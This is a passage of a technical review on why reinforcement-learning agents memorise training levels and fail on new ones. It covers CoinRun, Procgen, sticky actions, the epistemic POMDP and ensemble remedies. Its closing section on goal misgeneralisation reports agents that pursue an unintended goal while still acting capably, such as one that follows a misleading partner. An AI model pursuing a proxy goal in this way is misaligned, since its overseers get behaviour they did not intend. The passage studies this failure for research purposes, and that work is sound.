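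In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the baseline agent scored 7.47 on new levels, far above the random player's 3.28. Their version of CoinRun has different controls, so its random score may not be exactly 3.28. Still, training on 500 levels had evidently taught the agent a good deal about CoinRun in general, whatever it had also memorised.

In Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects keys in a maze, Keshari found almost the opposite. After 25 million steps on 200 levels, agents scored 6.94 on the training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels they scored 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play, so what they had learned did not measurably help there. Training for 8 million steps had given a training score of only 4.42 and about the same score on new levels. The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so training time may not be the only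 reason for the change.

How an agent chooses its actions in testing can matter as much as the number of levels. It can either sample each action from the network's probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Keshari's CoinRun tests, always taking the most likely action reduced the return on new levels from 5.72 to 3.57, which was indistinguishable from random play. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the agents chose actions in the same way.

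Mario, a platform game, is more like CoinRun than a maze is. *Stack more levels* (2026) reports experiments with three styles of Mario player: a runner, an enemy killer and a coin collector. Each trained on 100 to 50,000 levels and then had one life to finish each of 1,000 new levels. The runner's win rate rose from 9.1% with 100 training levels to 46.2% with 1,000 and 63.0% with 10,000. The collector's rose from 20.2% with 100 to 85.5% with 50,000, the best final result.

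The killer reached 82.3% with 10,000 levels but 68.0% with 50,000. All agents had the same total training time, so they played each level less often in the largest set. The paper suggests that fighting enemies may take more practice than running or collecting. The runner gained less than two percentage points from the last 40,000 levels and still lost on about a third of new ones, so a shortage of training levels was probably no longer its main problem.

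## Why the best policy for new levels can be second-best on every training level

An agent will misjudge something on some new levels, however many levels it trains on. A good agent would allow for this by looking before it acts, choosing options that are acceptable whatever turns out to be true, and trying something else when a first attempt fails. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that standard training gives an agent no reason to learn these habits, because the agent has already learned facts about the training levels that it wouldn't know about a new level, even if the whole level were visible on the screen.

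Their introductory example is a robot zookeeper that must find its way around a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or read the zoo's map, which works perfectly in every training zoo. Training therefore favours the map. But the robot may have learned to read only the maps it trained on. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is the better policy for new zoos, although it was second-best in every training zoo.

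The two-route example gives the same result if the agent can take five extra steps to walk to the edge of the gap and see the landing spot before it chooses a route.

| Policy | Clear level | Hazardous level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route from memory | 6.69 | 5.47 | 6.45 |
| Look, then choose | 6.36 | 5.20 | 6.13 |
| Always the safe route | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

On a new level the first policy is unavailable, and looking is the best of the others, as it would be even if it took 16 steps. On a training level that the agent knows, looking only delays reaching the coin, so training discourages it even if it takes a single step.

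### The epistemic POMDP

A limited training set is consistent with many possible worlds, which agree about the training levels and disagree about others. Let D be the training data and M a possible world. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each world after training:

P(M | D) ∝ P(M) × P(D | M)

P(M) is the *prior*, the probability of the world M before any training, and P(D | M) is the probability that M would have produced the training data D.

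Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues use these probabilities to define a new game, the *epistemic POMDP* ("epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge). At the start of each episode, the game draws one world from P(M | D) and places the agent in it without telling the agent which world it is. The agent may see the complete state of that world, but the world's identity remains hidden, which makes the game partially observable. A policy's value in this game is its average value over the possible worlds:

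V_po(π) = E[V_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

Their first proposition is that V_po(π) equals the value we should expect the policy to have in the true world, if the true world was drawn from the prior. The proof is that, given the training data, the true world is M with probability P(M | D), so averaging over what the true world might be is the same calculation as averaging over episodes of the game. This result also covers trained policies, unlike Bertran and colleagues' Lemma 2, because it takes the training data as given and averages over what remains unknown.

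*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) points out that the epistemic POMDP is a way of interpreting the goal of doing well in one unknown world, and that no agent ever plays it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses this point to distinguish the epistemic POMDP from meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent actually faces a varied set of tasks and can practise adapting to them.

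### Guessing the same label again

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image-guessing task. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its category. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly. After each wrong guess, it loses a point and has to guess again for the same picture, up to a limit of 20 steps.

Every picture has one correct label, so an agent that could label every picture correctly would need neither memory nor randomness. Standard training on a limited set of pictures produces a policy that also uses neither and always gives the label it assigns the highest probability. On a new picture that label is sometimes wrong. The picture doesn't change after a wrong guess, so the agent repeats the same answer until time runs out.

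Suppose a new picture shows a T-shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. An agent that works by elimination guesses "T-shirt" first, then "coat" if that was wrong. It makes one wrong guess when the picture shows a coat and none otherwise, so it averages 0.36 wrong guesses per picture. An agent that always guesses "T-shirt" makes 20 wrong guesses when the picture shows a coat, so it averages 7.2.

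An agent without memory can avoid getting stuck by guessing at random. If it says "T-shirt" with probability q on every step, it makes an average of 1/q − 1 wrong guesses when the picture shows a T-shirt and 1/(1 − q) − 1 when it shows a coat. Ignoring the step limit, which hardly matters here, the overall average is

0.64/q + 0.36/(1 − q) − 1

This is lowest when 0.64/q² = 0.36/(1 − q)², so the two guessing probabilities are proportional to 0.8 and 0.6, the square roots of the label probabilities. The agent should therefore guess "T-shirt" with probability 4/7, and it then averages 0.96 wrong guesses.

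| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Elimination | 0.36 |
| Best policy without memory | 0.96 |
| Tossing a coin on every step | 1.00 |
| Always the most likely label | 7.20 |

The best policy without memory is only slightly better than tossing a coin, but both are far better than repeating the most likely label. With a limit of 20 steps, repeating the most likely label beats the square-root policy only if the agent is more than about 99% sure that label is correct.

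Once the agent has learned a training picture's label, elimination and a fixed guess both score perfectly. Elimination would help only earlier in training, while the agent is still making mistakes. A memory therefore makes elimination possible, but training gives the agent no lasting reason to use it.

In a blog post about the paper, Ghosh (2021) describes the same failure in mazes. An agent that can see the whole maze misjudges one turn, walks into a wall and keeps walking into it. Some agents in the lava gridworld did this after the bridge had moved. This failure may also help explain why Keshari's CoinRun agents did so much worse when they always took their most likely action, since an agent that samples its actions has some chance of getting unstuck.

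Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning to answer maths questions in one attempt, then gave it five attempts at each question. In about 70% of the cases where all five attempts failed, the model gave the same answer every time. Training had never included a second attempt, so it could not reward the model for changing its answer. Adding further attempts to training, with only a request to try again after each error, improved accuracy over several attempts by up to 14%.

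### Almost always optimal, and worse than chance

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the worlds the agent considers possible and still do worse than choosing actions at random.

Two possible worlds are enough for the proof. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always pays 0. Switching pays 1 in the first world, which has probability 0.99, and costs c in the second, which has probability 0.01. Always switching is optimal in the first world, so it is optimal with probability 0.99. Its average reward per step is

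0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × c

The average reward per step from always switching is negative if c is greater than 99. An agent that picks actions at random switches half the time, so it loses half as much. With c at 200, always switching loses an average of 1.01 per step and random choice loses 0.505. The same argument works for any probability below 1 if c is large enough.

Small repeated losses can have the same effect as a loss of 200 in one step, which may look contrived. In the guessing task, suppose the agent is 99% sure of "T-shirt" and the only alternative is "coat". If the limit is 1,000 steps instead of 20, always guessing "T-shirt" leads to an average of 10 wrong guesses, while tossing a coin at each step leads to about 1. The fixed guess is better only when the limit is below 100 steps. A classifier that is right 99% of the time does well in supervised learning, where each picture gets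 one guess, but an agent that is right just as often can do badly in a sequential task because it repeats its rare mistakes.

### Actions that are best in no possible world

The second negative result is that an uncertain agent's best policy may consist entirely of actions that are suboptimal in every possible world. An agent trained to find the best action for each world would then never learn the actions it needs.

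Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and three actions:

| Action | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that knew which world it was in would choose A or B and never C. An agent that doesn't know, and has no memory, earns 0.5 on average from any mixture of A and B, so its best policy is to always choose C. C is a hedge, like the safe route on a level where the agent can't see the landing spot.

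The proof by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues covers only policies without memory, and this example shows why that restriction matters. An agent that remembers its rewards and has ten choices to make can try A once, learn which world it is in, and choose correctly the other nine times. Its total averages 9.5, compared with 6 for always choosing C, and each of its actions is optimal in at least one of the worlds.

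An agent with memory may still need to take actions that would never be optimal if it knew which world it was in, because some actions are useful only for gathering information. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) discusses a standard example, the tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can open a door or listen first. Listening earns no reward, so an agent that knew where the tiger was would never do it. A planning method that solves the problem as if the tiger's position were known therefore never listens either. It values its first move at 100, but the actual value is 50 because it picks the wrong door half the time.

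### Why generic randomness is not enough

Randomness helped in the guessing task, but making the agent's policy more random everywhere can fail badly. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the best policy without memory is itself random. PPO's usual bonus for varied choices adds some randomness of this kind, since the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent is unsure about.

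The proof uses a binary tree, a path that repeatedly forks in two. In a simplified version, the agent passes ten forks, and only one path ends in a reward. After each failure, the agent returns to the start. The correct turn at each of the first nine forks is the same in every possible world, but at the last fork it is equally likely to be left or right.

The best policy without memory turns correctly at the first nine forks and tosses a coin at the tenth, so it needs two attempts on average. An agent that tosses a coin at every fork needs an average of 1,024.

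A compromise is to be equally random at every fork, taking the preferred turn with probability q. The average number of attempts is then

1 / (2 × q¹⁰ × (1 − q))

This is lowest when q is 10/11, at about 14 attempts. With 50 forks, an agent with the best uniform amount of randomness needs about 69 attempts, while one that is random only at the last fork still needs two. An agent with too little randomness keeps repeating the same mistake at the last fork, but adding more makes it likelier to take a wrong turn before it gets there.

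Zisselman and colleagues compared random actions with purposeful exploration in Maze. They trained ten networks to seek reward on 200 mazes. At each step, the agent followed one network's choice if at least six of the ten agreed. Otherwise one version of the agent took a random action, and another followed a separate policy trained to explore. The table also gives the scores of a single PPO agent.

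| Agent | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ten networks, random action on disagreement | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Ten networks, exploration on disagreement | 9.6 | 8.2 |

All four agents did almost equally well on the training mazes, so their scores there were a poor guide to which would do best on new mazes. Memory alone didn't help, as the guessing task would suggest. Random actions helped a little, and exploration helped much more.

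Exploring is harmless in Maze. In CoinRun, Zisselman and colleagues required only one network to agree on an action, so disagreement never triggered exploration, and the score on new levels was 8.8, compared with 8.6 for PPO. They warn that an agent should limit its exploration where a wrong action can be disastrous. A CoinRun agent that lands on an obstacle cannot try again, so looking and hedging are more useful to it than eliminating options by trying them.

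### What this adds to the instance argument

Bertran and colleagues' Lemma 3 concerns what an agent gains by identifying its training level, but the epistemic POMDP shows a drawback of training that remains even if the agent never does this. An agent may learn a sensible rule, such as following the map, and apply it successfully in every training zoo without recognising any of them. Training still gives it no reason to learn what to do when the rule fails.

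The two arguments also differ on what a good policy needs to know. In Bertran and colleagues' argument, the policy only needs to estimate the current state, because their ideal agent knows the rules of the game. In the epistemic POMDP, the agent is also unsure of the rules, or of how to interpret what it sees. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues prove that the best policy then needs the current state and a record of how events in the current episode have changed the probability of each possible world. They give the example of a room with four doors, where a picture indicates which door is unlocked. After trying a locked door, the agent is in the same state as before and sees the same picture, so it has no reason to try another door unless it remembers the failed attempt.

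The agent in the hidden mazes used its memory to recognise layouts from training. In a new maze, an agent needs memory to notice that its expectations were wrong, and training on a fixed set of levels rewards this only while the agent is still making mistakes on them.

Training discourages caution more strongly when it penalises extra time more heavily, as it did for the running jump. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that can go back and correct a reasoning step. It proves that with discounting or a limited number of steps, the standard training objective favours models that never need to go back, since correcting an error uses extra steps. Memorising the training answers is then optimal. Without discounting or a limit, a model that makes an error and corrects it can earn as much reward as one that memorised the answers, so the objective favours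 neither.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than a fixed one on new problems. In their example, the correct answer is at the end of one of several equally likely branches. With four branches, a fixed policy that commits to one succeeds a quarter of the time, whereas an adaptive policy rules them out one by one and always succeeds. The advantage grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, but so does the number of branches the adaptive policy may have to try, and the comparison includes no penalty for the extra attempts.

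### The assumption about the prior

A policy's value in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected value in the true world only if the prior is *well-specified*, meaning that the true world was drawn from it. Nobody can write down such a prior for CoinRun, so researchers train several networks and treat their disagreements as a rough guide to what the training data don't determine, as Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues do in their LEEP algorithm.

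Some errors in the prior do little harm. If the label probabilities in the guessing task are really the other way round, with 0.36 for "T-shirt" and 0.64 for "coat", the average number of wrong guesses rises from 0.36 to 0.64 with elimination, and from 7.2 to 12.8 with always guessing "T-shirt". An agent that can change its guess depends less on starting with the right probabilities. But if the picture shows a bag, and the agent has given that label zero probability, elimination rules out both of its candidates and the theory doesn't determine what it should do next.

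Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated how much a wrong prior can cost. They studied Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possible world from the agent's current beliefs at each step and takes the best action for that world. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent with the wrong prior loses at most

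2 × H² × d

compared with one that has the right prior. H is the number of steps, and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. With 20 steps and a d of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.8 out of a possible 20. With a d of 0.01, the limit is already 8. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for the worst priors nothing much better is possible, and they extend the result to partially observable games. The longer the task, the more accurate the prior has to be for the guarantee to be useful, and a CoinRun attempt takes around 50 steps.

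The negative results show only that standard training fails on some sets of possible worlds, so they don't depend on finding the right prior. How often real tasks resemble those sets is an empirical question. In their position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that agents trained on fixed data increasingly keep learning or adapting in use, so training should preserve memory, exploration and the ability to correct mistakes. An agent that has learned never to try an action may not discover later that the action works. The paper presents the epistemic POMDP as one principled way to preserve these abilities.

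## Training methods that weaken memorised shortcuts

A memorised shortcut earns reward when a level responds the same way on every attempt, the network stores what worked there, and the agent acts on it. Some training methods make outcomes less repeatable, and others limit what the network can store. Ensembles of policies make an agent less likely to take a shortcut that works on only a few levels. Supplying new levels during training removes the repetition that memorising depends on.

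Return on new levels is a better measure of how well a remedy works than the generalisation gap, because an agent that plays badly on all levels also has a small gap.

### Adding noise to actions and starting positions

Atari 2600 games are a standard test for reinforcement-learning agents, and most researchers run them in software called the Arcade Learning Environment. In its original version, nearly every game starts in the same state and responds the same way to the same inputs, so each game is in effect a single instance.

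*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) uses an algorithm called the Brute to show how well an agent can do by replaying actions. The Brute stores every history it has tried in a tree much like those of Kearns and colleagues. It follows the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one, and never learns what anything on the screen means. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

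Machado and colleagues then added *sticky actions*. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it just chose. The table compares the Brute and DQN after 50 million frames of play. DQN chooses its actions based on the current images.

| Game | The Brute: no noise / sticky actions | DQN: no noise / sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
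| Asterix | 6,909 / 308 | 3,501 / 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 / 428 | 4,687 / 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 / 0.0 | 32.2 / 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 / 81 | 1,397 / 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 / 148 | 673 / 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed because it could no longer reproduce its memorised sequences. If a sequence has ten button changes, the probability that all ten happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. After one late change, the Brute has a history it has probably never encountered, while DQN receives a slightly different image and responds to that.

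Random starts are a weaker remedy. In a common version, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps at the start of the game. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that this gives only 30 possible starting states, so memorising is harder but still possible. The game is still deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well.

Sticky actions have since become common in Atari research. The software described in *Dopamine* (2018) uses them by default. The paper reports that they usually lower the scores of the two neural-network agents tested, but that the better agent still scores higher.

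Zhang and colleagues tested whether such noise also stops neural networks from memorising levels. They trained agents in their simplest mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both, and found that the noise did not reliably prevent overfitting. This noise changes the agent's path but not the level, so an agent that recognised a maze could still use what it had learned about the objects there.

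Sticky actions can discourage shortcuts that need exact timing, but an agent can keep those that rely only on knowing where the hazards are. In the two-route example, the blind jump on a clear level is worth 6.69, compared with 5.47 for the safe route. Sticky actions delay a quarter of the agent's jumps. If taking off even one step late kills the agent, the jump's value falls to about 5.02 and the safe route becomes the better choice. If the agent can take off one step late and still land safely, only 6.25% of jumps fail. The jump is then worth about 6.27, so training still favours it.

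Cobbe and colleagues had more success with noise in CoinRun. They trained agents on 500 levels and either replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones or increased the bonus for varied choices. Each change improved the score on new levels more than any of the standard methods they tried for reducing overfitting. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the agents with noise trained for 512 million steps and some of the others for 256 million.

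In Zhang and colleagues' mazes with random rewards, no general skill could earn a high reward, so agents had nothing better to learn when noise was added. A CoinRun agent, however, can succeed by playing carefully as well as by memorising. Random actions near an obstacle may kill it even on a familiar level, so it has a reason to keep a safe distance, a habit that also helps on new levels. This explanation is plausible, but Cobbe and colleagues did not test it, and they expect the benefit of noise to vary considerably between games.

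### Limiting what the network can store

A *weight penalty* adds a term to the training loss that grows with the squares of the network's weights. Fitting a peculiarity of one level then lowers the loss only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty on the larger weights it needs. Rules that help on many levels can meet this condition more easily.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels with weight penalties of several strengths, and 10⁻⁴ worked best. They also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout worked best at a rate of 10%, but it narrowed the gap between training and test performance less than the weight penalty did, and the agents took longer to train.

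Image masking makes levels harder to recognise by sight. Cobbe and colleagues' version of Cutout covers rectangles of the image with random colours, so an agent cannot rely on seeing the same patch of background every time. Masking does little to stop an agent from identifying a level by its events, such as meeting two enemies before the first platform, because the same events occur when part of the scenery is hidden.

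Masking and batch normalisation each improved scores on new levels. Combining both with a weight penalty raised scores only slightly more than using any one of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the three methods may address similar causes of overfitting.

This overlap may partly explain why the weight penalty alone had so little effect in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, since their baseline agent already used batch normalisation. Their penalty was also only 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the strength that Cobbe and colleagues found best, although the best strength may have differed between the two studies because the agents differed in other ways, including the LSTM.

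An *information bottleneck* limits storage more directly. It charges the agent for the information that its internal features carry about what it has observed:

maximise value − β × (information in the features)

β is the penalty per nat of information. The aim is consistent with Lemma 4, in which a policy that carries less information about its training levels has a smaller maximum generalisation gap.

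The information penalty applies to useful information too. In the two-route example, a fifth of the levels are hazardous, so knowing whether a landing spot is clear takes about 0.5 nats. This knowledge raises the agent's value by about 1, so the penalty for storing it in full outweighs the gain if β is above about 2. If the hazard is in plain view, noticing it takes the same amount of information and raises the value by the same amount. A penalty high enough to stop the agent from memorising the hazard would therefore stop it from looking as well. A bottleneck helps only if memorised facts need more information for the same reward than general ones do, which is likely when a general rule applies to many levels and each memorised fact to only one.

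### Letting the average policy collect the experience

Bertran and colleagues designed their ensemble to make an agent's shortcuts compete with the preferences of policies trained on other levels. It works as follows:

1. Divide the 500 training levels into ten separate groups.
2. Give all groups one shared network, which turns images and past events into a summary. This network includes the LSTM.
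3. Give each group its own small output layers, one for a policy and one for a value estimate.
4. At every step, on every level, average the ten policies' action probabilities and draw the action from this average.
5. Use the experience from each level to update its own group's output layers and the shared network.
6. On new levels, play with the average policy.

Suppose a running jump is safe on the levels in one group, and that group's policy would jump with probability 0.95. The other nine policies haven't learned to make the jump, and each would do so with probability 0.05. The average policy then jumps with probability (0.95 + 9 × 0.05) / 10, or 0.14. The group's own policy would complete a route with three such jumps about 86% of the time, but the average policy completes it only about 0.3% of the time, so the whole route rarely appears in the group's training data. If a jump works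 well across most groups, most policies make it with high probability and the average policy makes it often.

Because the average policy chooses the actions, each group learns from behaviour that differs from its own. Bertran and colleagues correct for this with *importance weights*. If a group's policy would have taken an action with probability 0.95 and the average policy took it with probability 0.14, that experience should count about 6.8 times as much. They keep the accumulated weights between 0.5 and 2 in the value estimates because very large weights make learning unstable.

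Each group could still learn its own shortcuts if the weights were exact and experience were unlimited, because the correction is designed to recover what the group's policy would have learned from its own play. Much of the protection against shortcuts during training must therefore come from the small amount of experience and the limits on the weights.

Bertran and colleagues tested this step by comparing their method with a similar ensemble in which each group's policy collected its own experience. The original method did better on new CoinRun levels and behaved more like the agent trained on unlimited levels. Its policies also became more alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.92 between their output weights (1 means the weights point in the same direction). The similarities in the other ensemble were more spread out. In both ensembles, the value layers differed more than the policy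 output layers, which Bertran and colleagues expected because levels can differ in value even when the same policy is best on all of them.

This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the two ensembles differed only in who collected the experience. But the experiment used only one game, and it compared returns and overall behaviour without checking whether the agents took fewer blind jumps.

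In another test, the agents trained for 64 million more steps on 500 different levels. The ensemble lost less of its performance on the old levels than the agents with a weight penalty, with or without Cutout, and did better on the new levels. This suggests that it had not mainly memorised the first 500.

The shared network remains a weak point. A NeurIPS reviewer of Bertran and colleagues' paper noted that the ensemble can reduce specialisation in the policies, but that the paper did not discuss specialisation in the shared summary. Every group trains this summary, which is also used for ten value estimates. Raileanu and Fergus's results suggest that value estimation tends to bring level-specific information into shared features. Bertran and colleagues rely partly on the weight penalty to keep this information out.

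Dividing the levels also leaves each group with only 50, which Bertran and colleagues assume is enough to be representative. In the two-route example, a random group of 50 has about a 44% chance of making "always jump" look better than caution, compared with 17% for the full set of 500. Averaging over ten groups partly offsets this, but a policy trained on one group may still learn a bad general rule from an unrepresentative sample without memorising any level.

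### LEEP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues started from the epistemic POMDP, in which a good policy has to do well across all the worlds that are consistent with the training levels. Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), uses different samples of the training levels as rough stand-ins for those worlds:

1. Draw four samples from the 200 training levels, with replacement, so that a sample can include some levels more than once and leave others out.
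2. Train a separate network on each sample with PPO. Each policy collects its own experience.
3. Build a combined policy. For each action, take the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined policy.
5. On new levels, play with the combined policy.

The penalty is the KL divergence between a policy and the combined one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues justify it with a lower limit on the combined policy's value, averaged over the samples:

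V(combined) ≥ average V(each policy on its own sample) − K × average √KL

If every policy does well on its own sample, a single policy that closely imitates them all must also do well. With a heavy enough penalty, the best solution for the ensemble provably gives a combined policy that is optimal across the samples. This is because four identical policies incur no penalty, so the ensemble can always do at least as well as the best single policy.

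This proof motivates LEEP, but the method as implemented does not meet the proof's conditions, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. For four policies, a maximum reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires a penalty weight of about 35,000. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues used a weight of 1, which they chose by testing several values on Maze. They also used the KL divergence instead of its square root.

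LEEP was compared with PPO on four Procgen games that had shown large generalisation gaps, with five runs per game. On new levels, LEEP scored higher in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the two scored about the same, though LEEP's runs varied less. LEEP had a smaller generalisation gap than PPO in all four games. Its training return was at least as high as PPO's, so the smaller gap was not the result of worse play on the training levels.

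The difference was most striking in Maze with only 50 training levels. PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, which moves at random. LEEP avoided this decline.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues also tested which parts of LEEP mattered in Maze and Heist. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO in Maze but worse than LEEP, so using several networks explains only part of the gain. Averaging the policies also did worse than taking the highest probabilities. Distral, an earlier method that links policies trained on different tasks, sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve play on new ones as LEEP did.

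LEEP trained four policies on the same total number of game steps as PPO, so each policy had a quarter of the experience. It needed more computing power than PPO. Training for 50 million steps took about five hours on four graphics processors, one per policy, and memory limits made a larger ensemble impractical.

### How the two ensembles differ

| | Bertran and colleagues | LEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 10 | 4 |
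| Training levels | 500, in separate groups | 200, in overlapping samples |
| Networks | One shared network with separate output layers | Four separate networks |
| Experience collected by | The average policy | Each policy for itself |
| Policies kept similar by | Shared behaviour during training | A penalty for disagreement |
| Combined policy | Average probability of each action | Highest probability of each action, rescaled |
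| Games tested | CoinRun | Maze, Heist, BigFish, Dodgeball |

Bertran and colleagues linked the policies in an ensemble during training through shared behaviour, and Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues linked them with a penalty. In both papers, the linked ensemble did better on new levels than the same ensemble without the link.

LEEP is less suited to removing shortcuts that work on a single level because its samples overlap. A standard sample of 200 draws contains about 127 different levels, and more than half of all levels appear in at least three of the four samples. Most of the policies can learn the same shortcut on one of these levels, which leaves little disagreement for the penalty to reduce. In Bertran and colleagues' method, each level belongs to only one of ten groups, so the other nine policies never train on it.

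The two methods also differ when one policy disagrees with the others. Suppose one of LEEP's four policies would jump with probability 0.95 and the other three with probability 0.05. Averaging the four gives a 27.5% chance of jumping. LEEP takes the highest probability that any policy gives each action, which is 0.95 for both jumping and taking the safe route. It then rescales these to sum to 1, which gives a 50% chance of jumping.

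Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues chose this rule so that the combined policy would not rule out an action that any of its members rated highly. The rule suits Maze, where an agent that has misread the walls can get unstuck by trying another direction. A CoinRun agent may die the first time it takes a bad action that only a few members favour, so averaging is probably safer there. Neither paper tested both rules in a game where mistakes are fatal, so LEEP's result does not show that Bertran and colleagues should have used a different rule.

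### Unlimited levels

If training uses an unlimited supply of levels, so that every attempt is on a new one, the agent has no memorised route to follow. In the two-route example, looking before choosing then becomes the best policy in training as well as on unseen levels.

Training on more levels does not necessarily require more steps. Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun agent with unlimited levels encountered about two million of them in the same 256 million steps that the other agents spent on smaller sets. Harder games can take far longer. In CoinRun-Platforms, training was still unfinished after two billion steps, and with unlimited levels it took about six billion.

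The main difficulty with training on generated levels is building the generator. CoinRun's designers could write one because the game is simple, but many tasks have no easy source of realistic variations. An agent can also learn patterns specific to the generator. If the generator never puts a hazard after a wide gap, a running jump across one is safe on every level it can produce but may be fatal on a human-designed level. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on the generator used in training.

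Training on more levels has the broadest support of any remedy covered here, from the early maze and CoinRun experiments to the 2026 Mario experiments. However, the Mario runner's results show that the benefit can level off.

### Levels chosen to expose the agent's weaknesses

Random generation can waste training on levels that the agent already plays well. Adaptive methods use the agent's performance to choose which levels it trains on next. If they only reorder a fixed set, the levels still repeat and the agent can memorise them. To remove a memorised shortcut, adaptive methods have to create levels where that shortcut fails.

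Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) propose a method of this kind for simulated household robots in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*. In their opening example, which closely resembles a memorised route, an agent finds the fridge in its training apartment but fails to reach it from the same starting point after the furniture has moved.

The system gives a language model a top-down picture of the agent's path through an apartment. The model judges whether the agent succeeded, lists weaknesses such as passing too close to furniture, and suggests what kind of change would expose them. In a second step, the same model turns these suggestions into specific changes, moving or rotating one object at a time. A separate program stops an object before it collides with another, and the model receives an updated picture before making its next change. The agent would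 then train in the altered apartment, and the cycle would repeat.

Making small changes to familiar levels is a promising way to weaken a shortcut. In CoinRun, the agent could train on the edited level proposed earlier as a test, which has an obstacle where the agent usually lands. The background and opening would still look the same, so the agent would lose reward if it relied on them to decide that the jump was safe. A completely new level might not look familiar enough to trigger the shortcut.

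Yeo and colleagues have shown only that the system can produce such apartments. They have not yet trained an agent in them or compared the results with random generation. They also report that language models can misjudge the spatial effects of their own changes, so they experimented with prompting the model to check each change.

A level generator optimised only to make the agent fail will produce impossible levels, so Yeo and colleagues require the task to remain solvable. Other methods choose tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, or levels where its return is well below the best achievable.

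Training on levels that are solvable but have too many hazards can make an agent too cautious. Suppose hazards occur on 10% of the levels the agent will face after training. If it doesn't know which level it is on and can't look ahead, it should always jump, because jumping has an expected return of 6.02 and the safe route 5.47. But if an adaptive generator puts hazards on half of the training levels, the agent learns to take the safe route every time, which lowers its expected return after training by about 0.55.

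## How the failure relates to goal misgeneralisation

A CoinRun agent trained on enough levels learns to reach the coin on levels it has never seen. But the generator puts every coin at the far right, so the same training could equally have taught it to run to the far right. Both behaviours earn the same score until someone moves the coin. If the agent then avoids every obstacle, runs past the coin and stops at the end of the level, it is still skilled but is pursuing the wrong goal.

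### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralisation for agents that train in one kind of environment and then act in another. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in the new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They call the training reward the intended objective, and the reward that fits the agent's behaviour the behavioural objective.

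Their formal version compares two explanations of the path an agent takes:

P_agent(path) > P_device(path)

An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and its paths are, on average, better explained by the pursuit of a goal than by fixed reactions. The test compares two probabilities for each path. The first is the path's probability if it came from an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy that follows fixed reactions without optimising anything.

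Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any learning system and add the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable if it would need only a little further training to achieve that goal. Their definition concerns behaviour, so the network need not contain any representation of a goal.

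In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often showed it the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept losing points. The agent could see its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

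### Moving the coin

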